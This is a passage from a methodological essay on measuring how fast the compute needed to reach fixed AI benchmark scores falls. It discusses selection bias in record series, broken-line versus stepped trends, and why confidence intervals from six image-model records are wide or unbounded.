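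With sixteen candidates at equal intervals over seven years, true progress of 0.765 halvings a year and noise of a factor of two, *c* is 0.36, *b* is 0.78 and *P* is 0.37. The effective number of competitors levels off at 2.7 and the offset at 0.78 halvings, so the running minimum ends up about 1.7 times too low. Without progress, the same noise would make it 4.5 times too low by the sixteenth model. With normal noise it would be 3.4 times too low, because the normal distribution produces fewer very low estimates than the Gumbel distribution.

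Under these assumptions, about seven of the sixteen models should set records, compared with 3.4 if there were no progress. Hernandez and Brown's six records would be unsurprising under these assumptions but rather many if there were no progress.

### What tilts the line

The offset starts at zero, because the first model has no competitors, and then grows. In the example, it reaches 0.38 halvings with the second model and 0.70 with the fifth, then rises slowly to 0.78. An analyst who compares the first model with the last therefore overestimates the true gain by 0.78 halvings.

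The first model also has the most leverage in the image series. With the actual dates of the six records and noise of a factor of two, this effect would make a true halving time of about 18 months look like 15.7 months. If the noise were a factor of 1.4, the true halving time would be about 16.2 months. The noise may be closer to 1.4, since all six records lie within about a third of the fitted line. But the close fit doesn't prove this, because the lowest of several normally distributed estimates varies less than a single estimate does.

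Leaving AlexNet out removes most of this effect, because the other records all had competition. The halving time then rises to 16.8 months, as expected if selection bias had shortened it. But the rise could also come from AlexNet's unusually long training run, and a single series is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

A growing number of candidates tilts the line in the same direction. Krug describes a model Yang used to study why athletes break Olympic records so often. In each round, a new group of equally able competitors tries to beat all the earlier ones. The chance of a new record is the size of the new group divided by the total number of competitors so far. If the groups grow exponentially, records eventually come at a steady rate, even though nobody gets better. Yang estimated that the groups grow by about 8% between Games, which gives a chance of only about 7%, and concluded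 that population growth could not explain the many Olympic records. That result led Ballerini and Resnick to study populations that improve.

Gembris and colleagues compare adding participants to compressing the time axis, since more attempts fit into each year. They expected German reunification, which raised the population from about 60 to 80 million, to have little effect, because the best of *n* results improves very slowly as *n* grows.

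In AI the number of candidate models can grow much faster. If it doubled each year, Gumbel noise of a factor of two would add 0.54 halvings a year to the fitted slope, whatever the true rate. Even with no progress, the analyst would find a halving time of 22 months. Normal noise would have a smaller effect. Going from 16 equal models to 32 lowers the expected minimum by 0.30 halvings, and each further doubling lowers it by less. Analysts rarely know which kind of noise they have, because that depends on how often an estimate is badly wrong.

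This problem is small in the image series. Dated by the papers that introduced them, Hernandez and Brown's candidates number one in 2012, none in 2013, two in 2014, three in 2015, four in 2016, two in 2017, three in 2018 and one in 2019, with no lasting growth after the sparse first years. The number of candidates may keep growing in lists of recent models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, a doubling roughly every 13 months. Those are large models and not necessarily candidates for a low-compute record, but an analyst who tracks a recent score should count the candidates per year before trusting the slope.

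Noise that changes over time can make the line too steep or too flat. Suppose three equally good models compete for the record, and the standard deviation of the noise grows from a factor of two to a factor of four, perhaps because developers disclose less. The expected minimum of three normal estimates is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the offset grows from 0.85 to 1.7 halvings, which adds a false gain of 1.8 times. Krug found that widening noise also produces more records. For noise with exponential tails, the expected number grows with the square of log *n* rather than with log *n*. If estimates become more accurate over time, an early estimate that is much too low can hold the record against better models with accurate estimates, which makes the line too flat.

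### Progress compared with noise

How much these effects matter depends on the yearly trend divided by the standard deviation of the noise. This ratio differs widely between temperature series. For daily temperatures between 1960 and 2010, the review *Records in stochastic processes* reports that yearly warming was about 1% of the standard deviation. The theory predicts that after 30 years of such warming, heat records will be about 27% more frequent than in a stable climate. Annual global averages vary much less from year to year, and their records in the decade before the review were about 2,800% more frequent than in a stable climate.

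If the noise has a standard deviation of a factor of two, yearly progress in the image series is about 77% of that standard deviation. This ratio of trend to noise is far higher than the one for daily temperatures, so most of the fall in the running minimum is real. A slower trend with the same noise would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

Measurement error also changes the number of records. Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013), in *Record-Breaking Statistics for Random Walks in the Presence of Measurement Error*, simulated a random walk, in which each position is the last one plus a random step, and counted how often it reached a new maximum. Adding noise to each reading created false records. Requiring a new record to beat the old maximum by a set margin reduced the count. With exponentially distributed steps, a margin equal to the average step length cut the number of records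 by 63%. In both cases the number of records still grew with the square root of the number of steps. Each position in a random walk depends on earlier ones, unlike independent errors around a trend, so only the direction of these effects carries over to compute estimates.

If each new record in the image series had to use at least 1.5 times less compute than the lowest earlier value, only ShuffleNet v2 would drop out, and the halving time would be 15.5 months. If the required factor were two, only AlexNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet would remain, and the halving time would be 17.0 months. Requiring such a margin removes near-ties but does not correct selection bias, because an estimate that is far too low easily meets the requirement.

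### Errors in the opposite direction

Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was more likely to understate progress than exaggerate it, partly because the later networks had not been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. If such tuning halved the compute of all five later records, the fitted halving time would fall from 15.7 to 13.5 months. The error from the missing tuning would then be about as large as the error from selection with noise of a factor of two, but in the opposite direction.

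Counting whole epochs has a smaller effect in the same direction. A network that reaches the target partway through its fourth epoch is recorded as needing four, so its compute is overstated by up to a third. If EfficientNet had needed just over three epochs, the halving time would be about 15.0 months.

The effect of missing models is harder to judge. They always leave the running minimum too high, but their effect on the slope depends on when they would have appeared. A missing record makes the line too steep if it belongs near the start of the series, makes it too flat near the end, and hardly changes the slope in the middle. Adding the shrunken ResNet-50 to the six records, with a date of December 2015, changes the halving time only to 15.5 months.

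Databases also systematically omit some models. Epoch AI notes that its counts cover only publicly announced, notable models whose training compute it can estimate. A small model that matches an old score with little compute may attract too little attention to count as notable, and a company may not announce an efficient model.

The lowest noisy estimate tends to understate the least compute that anyone has used if the list of models is complete, the errors average zero on the logarithmic scale, and the first model does not owe its place to a low estimate. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for the model that truly used the least compute, which is right on average. The running minimum is therefore either too low or exactly right on average. Since the first model's estimate has no such bias, the total gain tends to be too large. This holds for any distribution of errors,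 but it can fail if even one model is missing from the list.

The direction of the error is much harder to establish when estimating the least compute possible. Selection makes the running minimum too low, while poor tuning and untried designs leave it too high. An analyst can know the net sign only if all the important errors push the same way, or if one is shown to be larger than the others combined. Statistical corrections such as Smith's likelihood method, which estimates the trend and the noise together, account for selection but not for poor tuning or missing models. Retraining the record models would help more, because the errors in the new measurements would be unrelated to the ones that put these models on the list. Tuning each network for the target score would also reduce the upward error. Hernandez and Brown did only light tuning and published one compute value per network, so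 nobody can tell from their data whether 16 months is too short or too long for the least compute possible.

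## One steady exponential, a broken line or a few jumps

Describing the image records with a halving time of 15.7 months assumes that the required compute fell at one steady rate for seven years. The rate might instead have changed partway through, or most of the fall might have come from a few inventions with little progress between them. These possibilities lead to different forecasts, and six records are too few to show which is right.

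### Three formulas

The steady exponential is the straight line fitted earlier, with C(t) as the compute needed after *t* years:

log₂ C(t) = a − ht.

A broken line has one slope up to the break, at date τ, and another slope after it:

log₂ C(t) = a − h₁t up to τ,

log₂ C(t) = a − h₁τ − h₂(t − τ) after τ.

The two pieces meet at τ, so the rate of progress changes there but compute does not jump.

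If progress comes from separate inventions, the formula is a staircase:

log₂ C(t) = a − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ),

where the sum covers every invention made by date *t*, and each *s* is the number of halvings that the invention saves. An invention that cuts compute to a quarter has *s* = 2.

A running minimum always looks like a staircase because it changes only when a model sets a record. If methods improved slightly every week but record-setting models came out only once a year, the chart would still show yearly steps. A staircase with one step per record also fits any series perfectly, so its fit is not evidence that methods improved in jumps.

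### Halving times between successive records

The rate at which the required compute falls varies widely from one record-setting image model to the next. The table uses compute values from the appendix of Hernandez and Brown and dates from OpenAI's website.

| From | To | Months between them | Reduction in compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 27.5 | 4.3 times | 13 |
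| GoogLeNet | MobileNet | 31.0 | 2.6 times | 23 |
| MobileNet | ShuffleNet | 2.5 | 1.9 times | 3 |
| ShuffleNet | ShuffleNet v2 | 11.9 | 1.2 times | 46 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | EfficientNet-b0 | 10.9 | 1.8 times | 13 |

The longest halving time is 16 times the shortest, yet a straight line through the same six records accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.98).

Compute fell by 5.5 halvings over the whole series, and no record is more than 0.4 halvings from the line for one steady exponential. These misses are small compared with the total fall, but they matter much more between two records that are close in time. MobileNet lies 0.39 halvings above the line, and ShuffleNet, 77 days later, lies 0.35 below it. The line predicts a fall of 0.16 halvings in those 77 days, but the actual fall was 0.90.

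The high R² is also weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, because a running minimum can only fall, even without progress. Suppose the total number of equally good models doubled every year, from 1 to 32 in five years. With normally distributed noise, a straight line fitted to the expected lowest estimate for each year would have an R² of 0.99. Any single series would be more ragged than this average, but it would still trend down.

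Trends can also look smooth because they combine many problems. Hernandez and Brown compare their result with the speed of software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation, which doubled every 13 months over 21 years. They attribute the surprising regularity of that trend partly to the benchmark, which added up the solving times for 1,892 problems of varying difficulty. A sudden speedup on one problem hardly changes such a total, but a series of records for a single target has no such averaging.

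### Why six records cannot show a break

A broken line fits the six records best when the break falls somewhere between June 2012 and September 2014, with only AlexNet before it. The first piece passes through AlexNet, and the second is the line fitted to the other five records, with a halving time of 16.8 months. Adding the break reduces the sum of squared distances from the line by only 15%.

Every break date in that range fits equally well, but the halving time before the break depends on the date chosen. It is 10.6 months for a break in June 2013 and 13.4 months for one in September 2014.

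An analyst who wants to know whether a broken line is worth its extra complexity can use the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each fitted quantity. Hurvich and Tsai (1989), in *Regression and Time Series Model Selection in Small Samples*, recommended a version with a heavier penalty for short series:

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1).

Here *n* is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line, and *K* is the number of fitted quantities, including the size of the noise. The model with the lower value is preferable. A straight line has three fitted quantities (its height, its slope and the noise), and a joined line with an unknown break has five (a height, two slopes, the break date and the noise).

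With six points and *K* = 5, the last term divides by 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, so the criterion is undefined.

| Points | Penalty for a straight line | Penalty for a broken line | How much the break must reduce RSS to be preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | undefined | no comparison possible |
| 7 | 14 | 70 | about 3,000 times |
| 8 | 12 | 40 | 33 times |
| 15 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 1.8 times |

For eight points, the penalty is 6 + 24/4 = 12 for the straight line and 10 + 60/2 = 40 for the broken line. To make up the difference through a better fit, the broken line needs 8 ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) to exceed 28, where RSS₁ is for the straight line and RSS₂ for the broken one. The ratio RSS₁/RSS₂ must therefore exceed e^3.5, or about 33. For fifteen points, the difference in penalties is only 8.5 and the required ratio is 1.8. Without the small-sample term, a ratio of 1.65 would be enough for eight points, and noise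 can easily produce that when a flexible line is fitted to so few points.

Even with fifteen points, the criterion probably makes a break too easy to accept. It counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but a search for the best date can place the break wherever noise bends the series.

The same search makes ordinary p-values too small. At the usual threshold, a standard test for a change at a date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. An analyst who tries many dates and reports the best one will get false alarms more often. Five independent tests would give at least one 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is usually lower, but still above 5%.

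*Hypothesis Testing When a Nuisance Parameter Is Present Only Under the Alternative* (Davies, 1987) offers a valid test for a break at an unknown date. The break date is the nuisance parameter in the title, since it has no meaning if there is no break. The method takes the largest test statistic over all possible dates and calculates an upper bound on the probability of getting one at least that large by chance if there were no break.

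For short series, simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of series with a constant slope and the same dates as the real series, finds the best break in each, and counts how often it looks as convincing as the break in the real series. For a record series, the simulation should generate all the candidate models and then pick out the records, because selection bias grows quickly over the first few models and then levels off, which can look like a break from fast progress to slow.

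### Tests on larger datasets

Two studies have looked for a change of pace in much more data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They fitted a line with one break to the scores of the models that were the most capable when released. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

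They also checked how often their method finds an acceleration that is not there, using artificial scores for models that improve at a constant rate (for example, 600 models over ten years). The method raised a false alarm in 38% of these series on average, and in 14 to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. When the slope really did double, the method detected it within two to three months at moderate noise.

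With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a single alarm is weak evidence of an acceleration. If one series in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, about 60% of alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Some outside evidence supports a change in 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete may have started doubling every four months that year instead of every seven, a 1.75-fold acceleration. The two results are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same leading models. Neither shows that the compute needed for a fixed score began to fall faster.

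*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is an older but more direct test of algorithmic progress. It analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but markedly so only for 2017. The paper concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that its approach was underpowered, so it could easily miss a smaller change.

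The 2017 result is uncertain because it is the most striking of five attempts and the data before 2017 are sparse, although it does coincide with the introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The same study also compared statistical models in which new methods made compute more efficient by the same factor at every scale with others in which the benefit of adding compute changed over time. Both kinds predicted held-out results about equally well, so the study could not determine which form progress had taken, even with a dataset of this size.

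### The case for jumps

In the image series, Hernandez and Brown trace the 44-fold gain to a handful of ideas. They credit sparsity (leaving out many of the connections in a network) with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. ShuffleNet v2 reached a 25-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalisation and residual connections. They link the last 1.8-fold gain, from EfficientNet, to architecture search.

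This attribution is rough, as it relies largely on what the inventors wrote about their own work, and Hernandez and Brown warn that inventors have an incentive to emphasise novelty. The inventors of batch normalisation reported a 14-fold saving at a different accuracy level, far more than the 5.8-fold saving left for it and residual connections together. The dates of the inventions also don't match the steps in the series. Batch normalisation and residual connections first contributed to a record in 2017, two years after they appeared.

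The more detailed case is language models, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods in 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Rebalancing model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. A 2020 recipe had put most additional compute into larger models, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increased size and data equally. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, so these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe progress as "punctuated", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

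Both large gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and measured their error in predicting text. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that the rest fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for transformers. An LSTM therefore needs a larger multiple of a transformer's compute as the target gets harder. It needed 7.9 times as much to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2017 gives a multiple of about 77.

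A single invention can look like steady exponential progress. If developers adopt transformers once and then only increase compute at the historical rate of about 4.1 times a year, their models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models show no algorithmic progress when measured against an ordinary transformer.

In a record series for a fixed score, the target does not move to larger scales, so the switch to transformers would appear as one step, or as a few steps if the first transformers were poorly tuned. The step would be larger for a harder target. A series of low-compute records and a study of the largest models could therefore give different rates of progress even if neither contained errors.

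### How far the small experiments reach

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their largest runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each piece of training text. The 352-fold gain applies at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 65,000 times as many.

A small error in the exponents produces a large error in the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is more secure than the estimated size of any one of them.

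Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. The gain from rebalancing was calculated from published formulas, not measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that developers followed the two recipes. The study did not test improvements in training data.

The study also assumed a fixed twofold gain, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate larger gains. One estimates 7 times for 10^22 operations and the other 20 times for 10^20, and both find that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the study understates how much of the progress depends on scale.

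The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimates a much smaller gain from the transformer, 6.6 times at 10^22 operations (95% interval 3.2 to 28.2), compared with 352 times at about the same scale in the newer study by Gundlach and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from the statistical model. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers the avoidable error by the same percentage at every scale, and modeled other progress as a steady exponential trend. Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with scale, which leaves little progress to attribute to a steady trend.

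Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain from the transformer and attribute a similar estimate, 60-fold, to Ho and colleagues. That attribution seems to be mistaken. Ho and colleagues mention a 61-fold gain only as an example, and the figure is Hernandez and Brown's result for a single translation target.

### What each shape implies for extrapolation

If the image series was a steady exponential, an analyst in May 2019 could have used all six records to forecast the next ones. A halving time of about 16 months implies a further 14-fold reduction in compute over five years.

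With a broken line, only the records after the break inform the forecast. A line through the last three image records gives a halving time of 21 months, or a 7-fold reduction over five years. A line through only the last two gives 13 months, or a 25-fold reduction. Allowing for a break keeps outdated records out of the forecast, but makes it depend heavily on the few that remain.

Ho and colleagues show how a forecast can go wrong when it ignores a break. They fitted a straight line to capability scores up to September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst possible date for the forecast, just as reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The line slightly underestimated the models of the following year, and all the later models that advanced the frontier were reasoning models.

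If compute falls in jumps, the past average is a poor guide to any particular period. Suppose that inventions arrive at random, at the image series' average rate of five in seven years, and that each reduces compute by the same factor of 2.1. There would then be a 24% chance of no progress in the next two years. Over five years, there would be a 13% chance of at most one invention, which would reduce compute by no more than a factor of 2.1, and a 15% chance of six or more, which would reduce it at least 94-fold. In more than half of such series, at least one of the five waits would be as long as the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet.

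If the gains also depend on scale, a forecaster has to make an assumption about future compute. Using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 when compute is allowed to grow as it did. With compute held at 10^18 operations, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. An analyst who extends either rate is therefore assuming that another invention about as important as the transformer is coming. Forethought adds that more compute may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, so future progress could also be faster than the past rate at constant compute suggests.

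## How wide the uncertainty is with so few points

Even if the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy fell at one steady rate, six records are too few to measure that rate precisely. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute halved every 16 months, but they published no uncertainty interval. Analysts can calculate one in several ways. The usual method gives 13 to 19 months, while another defensible method gives a lower limit of 7 months and no upper limit. The intervals for the image series below were calculated separately, using the dates and compute values on OpenAI's website.

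### The textbook interval

The textbook method starts from how far the records scatter around the fitted line. Their squared distances from it add up to 0.357. Six points minus two fitted quantities (height and slope) leave four degrees of freedom, so the typical distance is

s = √(0.357/4) = 0.30 halvings,

or a factor of 1.23 in compute. The standard error measures how much the slope would typically vary if the same process produced six new values on the same dates:

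SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)² = 0.299/√33.81 = 0.051 halvings a year.

A 95% interval extends 2.776 standard errors on either side of the slope:

0.765 ± 2.776 × 0.051 = 0.62 to 0.91 halvings a year.

Dividing 12 by each end gives halving times of 13.2 and 19.3 months.

With plenty of data the multiplier would be 1.96. It is larger here because the scatter is itself uncertain with only four degrees of freedom. A 95% interval for *s* runs from 0.18 to 0.86 halvings. The multiplier rises quickly as a series gets shorter, from 2.31 for ten records to 3.18 for five, 4.30 for four and 12.7 for three. Two records give no interval because they leave no scatter to measure.

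The 95% level holds only if the trend is a straight line and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The dates and the choice of models must also not depend on the compute values. Six records are too few to confirm that the trend is straight, and because the records are a running minimum, they violate most of the other conditions.

The errors are not independent, because each record has to be lower than the one before. If ShuffleNet's estimate had been far too low, the next record would have had to be lower still, or the list would have ended there. The compute values also determine which dates enter the fit, since a model is included only if it sets a record. Selecting the models with the lowest estimates also reduces the scatter, so 0.30 halvings is probably less than the noise in individual estimates, and the textbook interval is too narrow.

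### If each improvement builds on the last

The textbook method also treats every surprise as temporary. If one model lies well below the line, the next should be back near it. But good ideas last: once developers know about residual connections, they can use them in every later network. A random walk with drift allows for this by starting each step from the previous record, not from a fixed line:

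change in log₂ C = −hΔt + error, where the error has variance σ²Δt.

Δt is the time in years between two records, and *h* is again the number of halvings per year. Errors accumulate, so if compute happens to fall further than expected in one step, the whole later path is lower.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. Starting from past dates, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. On average, the random walk's forecasts were more accurate than those from a fitted trend line, especially over short periods. The six image records also contain five changes, although the time between records varies.

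The estimated drift is the total fall divided by the total time. The fall was 5.49 halvings in 6.99 years, which is 0.786 halvings a year, or one every 15.3 months. The records between the first and the last cancel out of the estimate and affect only its uncertainty.

| Step to | Years | Fall (halvings) | Fall expected at the average rate | Squared difference ÷ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
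| MobileNet | 2.58 | 1.34 | 2.03 | 0.18 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 2.56 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 6.99 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 3.01 |

Dividing 3.01 by four degrees of freedom gives σ² = 0.75, so σ is 0.87 halvings for a one-year step. The standard error of the drift is σ/√6.99 = 0.33 halvings a year, more than six times the textbook value. The 95% interval is

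0.786 ± 2.776 × 0.328 = −0.1 to 1.7 halvings a year.

At the fast end of the 95% interval, the compute needed halves every 7 months. The interval also includes a trend of zero, so the halving time has no finite upper limit. The compute needed did fall, but steps this erratic could produce such a fall by chance, without any long-run trend, often enough that the interval cannot exclude zero. The one-sided p-value for no trend is 0.037, and it would have to be below 0.025 for the interval to exclude zero.

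Nearly all of this width comes from the 11 weeks between MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which contribute 85% of the sum in the last column. Leaving out MobileNet doesn't change the drift but shrinks the interval to 10.5 to 28 months. Leaving out ShuffleNet instead gives 10 to 30 months.

The same step is also the best evidence against the random walk. Eleven weeks is hardly long enough to develop a network from the previous record holder, so developers probably worked on the two at the same time. A random walk should move little in so short a time, whereas independent errors around a line can easily put two neighbouring points far apart. If we set aside the overall level, the six records are about 90 times as likely under the best-fitting line with independent errors as under the best-fitting random walk. Without MobileNet, the ratio is below three. The data therefore favour the line, which has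 the narrow interval, but almost entirely because of one pair of networks. Farmer and Lafond found that most of their own series, often 15 or 20 points long, were much too short for the standard tests that distinguish the two kinds of model.

Normally distributed steps are only an approximation, because they can go up and a series of record lows cannot rise. A simple alternative model has only downward steps, which arrive at random times. If every step is the average size, 1.10 halvings, five steps in seven years are compatible with rates of 0.23 to 1.47 steps a year, or halving times of 7.5 to 47 months. The upper limit on the halving time is now finite, but letting step sizes vary would widen the range.

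Data can fit a line well even when errors accumulate from one point to the next. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitting a straight line to a random walk with no trend gives an R² of about 0.44 however long the series is, and the usual tests find a nonexistent trend far too often. The R² of 0.98 for the image records is much higher, but these records could only go down, which tends to raise R².

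Accumulating errors matter even more for forecasts. After τ years, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(τ + τ²/T), where *T* is the length of the series. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from uncertainty about the drift. For the five years after EfficientNet, the central forecast is a 15-fold reduction in compute, with a 95% interval from no reduction to about 2,000-fold. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts had squared errors about twice as large as this simple version of the model predicts, because good years for a technology tended to follow other good years. Even with 33 years of solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 price.

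### Why the interval belongs to the slope

The halving time is one divided by the slope, so lowering the slope changes the halving time more than raising it by the same amount. The textbook interval extends 0.143 on either side of the slope, which puts the limits for the halving time 2.5 months below the estimate and 3.6 months above it. This asymmetry grows as the trend slows. For example, a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 halvings a year lengthens the halving time from 5 to 10 years.

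A common shortcut calculates a standard error for the halving time itself by treating the curve 12/*h* as a straight line near the estimate. For the random walk, this gives 15.3 ± 17.7 months, or −2 to 33 months. This range includes halving times of a few days, which would need slopes far above 1.7 a year, but excludes a halving time of four years, which needs a slope of only 0.25.

*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that if the denominator of a ratio is uncertain and may be zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, whichever method is used. If a method always gives finite confidence limits, its 95% intervals can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. *Ratios* applies this warning to both the straight-line shortcut and the standard bootstrap. When the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no mean, so the average of many simulated halving times is meaningless, but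 the median of the slopes is still safe to use.

The set of plausible halving times sometimes splits in two. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes confidence regions made of two separate unbounded pieces, and the random walk gives such a region. Positive slopes correspond to halving times longer than 7 months. Negative slopes mean that the required compute is rising, doubling at most once every eight years. A running minimum cannot rise, so an analyst can drop the negative slopes, which leaves halving times from 7 months to infinity.

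An unbounded interval is a valid result, though it can look like a failed calculation. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, their intervals are no longer 95% reliable and may be much less so. In a study with many short record series, discarding those whose intervals have no finite upper limit would mainly remove slow or erratic trends.

### Resampling the records

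Many analysts use the bootstrap to avoid assumptions about the errors. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some models appear twice and others not at all. They fit the line again, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the slopes.

With six records, each resample contains four different models on average. AlexNet, which has the highest leverage, is missing from (5/6)⁶ = 33% of resamples, and 58% are missing at least one of AlexNet and EfficientNet. About 2% contain only two different models, and if those are MobileNet and ShuffleNet, the halving time is less than 3 months. The spread of results depends mostly on which dates were drawn, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the rate is over the full seven years.

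A bootstrap that resamples the distances from the fitted line, instead of the models, keeps all six dates. But the line was fitted to be as close to the points as possible, so these distances are too small on average. The resulting interval is roughly 14 to 18 months, about 40% narrower than the textbook interval for the slope. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that people tend to choose the bootstrap for small samples, where its simplest intervals are too narrow.

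Resampling all sixteen candidate models and rebuilding the record series each time is better, because leaving out one model can let another onto the list. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) reports this effect among models that set records for the most training compute, rather than the least. Seven models set such records between 2016 and 2022, but excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs with exceptionally high compute, raised the number to nine. For the original seven, the bootstrap interval for the doubling time was 2.3 to 19.3 months. The paper cautions against fitting trends to record-setters because outliers are likely to dominate them.

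A rebuilt series can still be missing the first model. AlexNet is the only candidate from before 2014, and 36% of resamples of all sixteen candidates leave it out. An analyst could keep AlexNet in every resample, but the interval would not reflect any uncertainty about AlexNet's compute.

More fundamentally, the ordinary bootstrap does not work for a minimum, because a resample contains only values already in the data and so can never have a lower minimum than the observed one. In resamples of the sixteen candidates, the lowest value is EfficientNet's 0.069 teraflop/s-days 64% of the time, ShuffleNet v2's 24% of the time and ShuffleNet's 8% of the time. Yet much of the real uncertainty is about values below 0.069, which could have come from models that nobody trained or from a different error in the estimate.

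More data would not help. *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* proves this for the largest value in a sample, and the smallest works the same way. If the values are spread evenly up to an unknown limit, the largest one almost surely falls a little short of it. In the bootstrap the observed maximum plays the part of the limit, and the resampled maximum equals it exactly with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

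which approaches 63% as *n* grows. The bootstrap therefore gives a 63% chance to a gap of exactly zero, an event that has no chance of happening in reality. The proof covers independent draws from one fixed distribution, and AI models come from a changing one. But each record is still the lowest of a few recent estimates, so resampling has the same blind spot.

The standard remedy is to draw fewer models than the data contain. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) cites conditions under which this "m out of n" bootstrap works for a maximum. As *On bootstrap sample size in extreme value theory* explains, the resample must be small compared with the full sample, but it must also be large enough to have a meaningful extreme. No resample size meets both requirements with only sixteen candidates. A resample of four would miss AlexNet 77% of the time and would often contain only one or two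 records. Loh (1984) showed in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods* that resampling can give valid intervals for an endpoint in some situations, but that result applies to large samples.

The bootstrap can also give a misleading interval if the analyst inverts each slope to get a doubling or halving time before taking the middle 95%. Sevilla and colleagues did the usual fit for 13 game-playing systems and found that training compute grew by 0.8 powers of ten a year, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.1. They gave the doubling time as 4.5 months, with an interval of −4.1 to 35.5 months. In some resamples the trend was slightly downward, which gives a large negative doubling time, while a slightly upward trend gives a large positive one. Cutting off the largest negative and positive times removes the slopes closest to zero, although these all belong at the slow end of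 the interval. The published interval therefore includes a doubling time of one day but not one of 40 months. Inverting the ends of the slope interval instead gives about 3 months at the fast end and an extremely long or unlimited time at the slow end.

### Simulating errors in compute

A simulation can include what the analyst knows about the accuracy of each compute estimate, which none of these methods uses. The analyst draws a plausible compute value for every candidate, rebuilds the record series, fits the slope, and repeats the process thousands of times. Sevilla and colleagues combined a simple version with their bootstrap, multiplying every estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. They chose this range because different ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much.

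If the six image records and their dates stay fixed, the slope's uncertainty can be calculated without simulation. Independent errors with a standard deviation of *d* halvings give the slope a standard deviation of *d*/√33.81, or about 0.17*d*.

| Error in each compute estimate | 95% range of the slope (halvings a year) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Random factor between ½ and 2 | 0.57 to 0.96 | 12.5 to 21 |
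| Standard deviation of a factor of 2 | 0.43 to 1.10 | 11 to 28 |
| Standard deviation of a factor of 4 | 0.09 to 1.44 | 8 to 132 |
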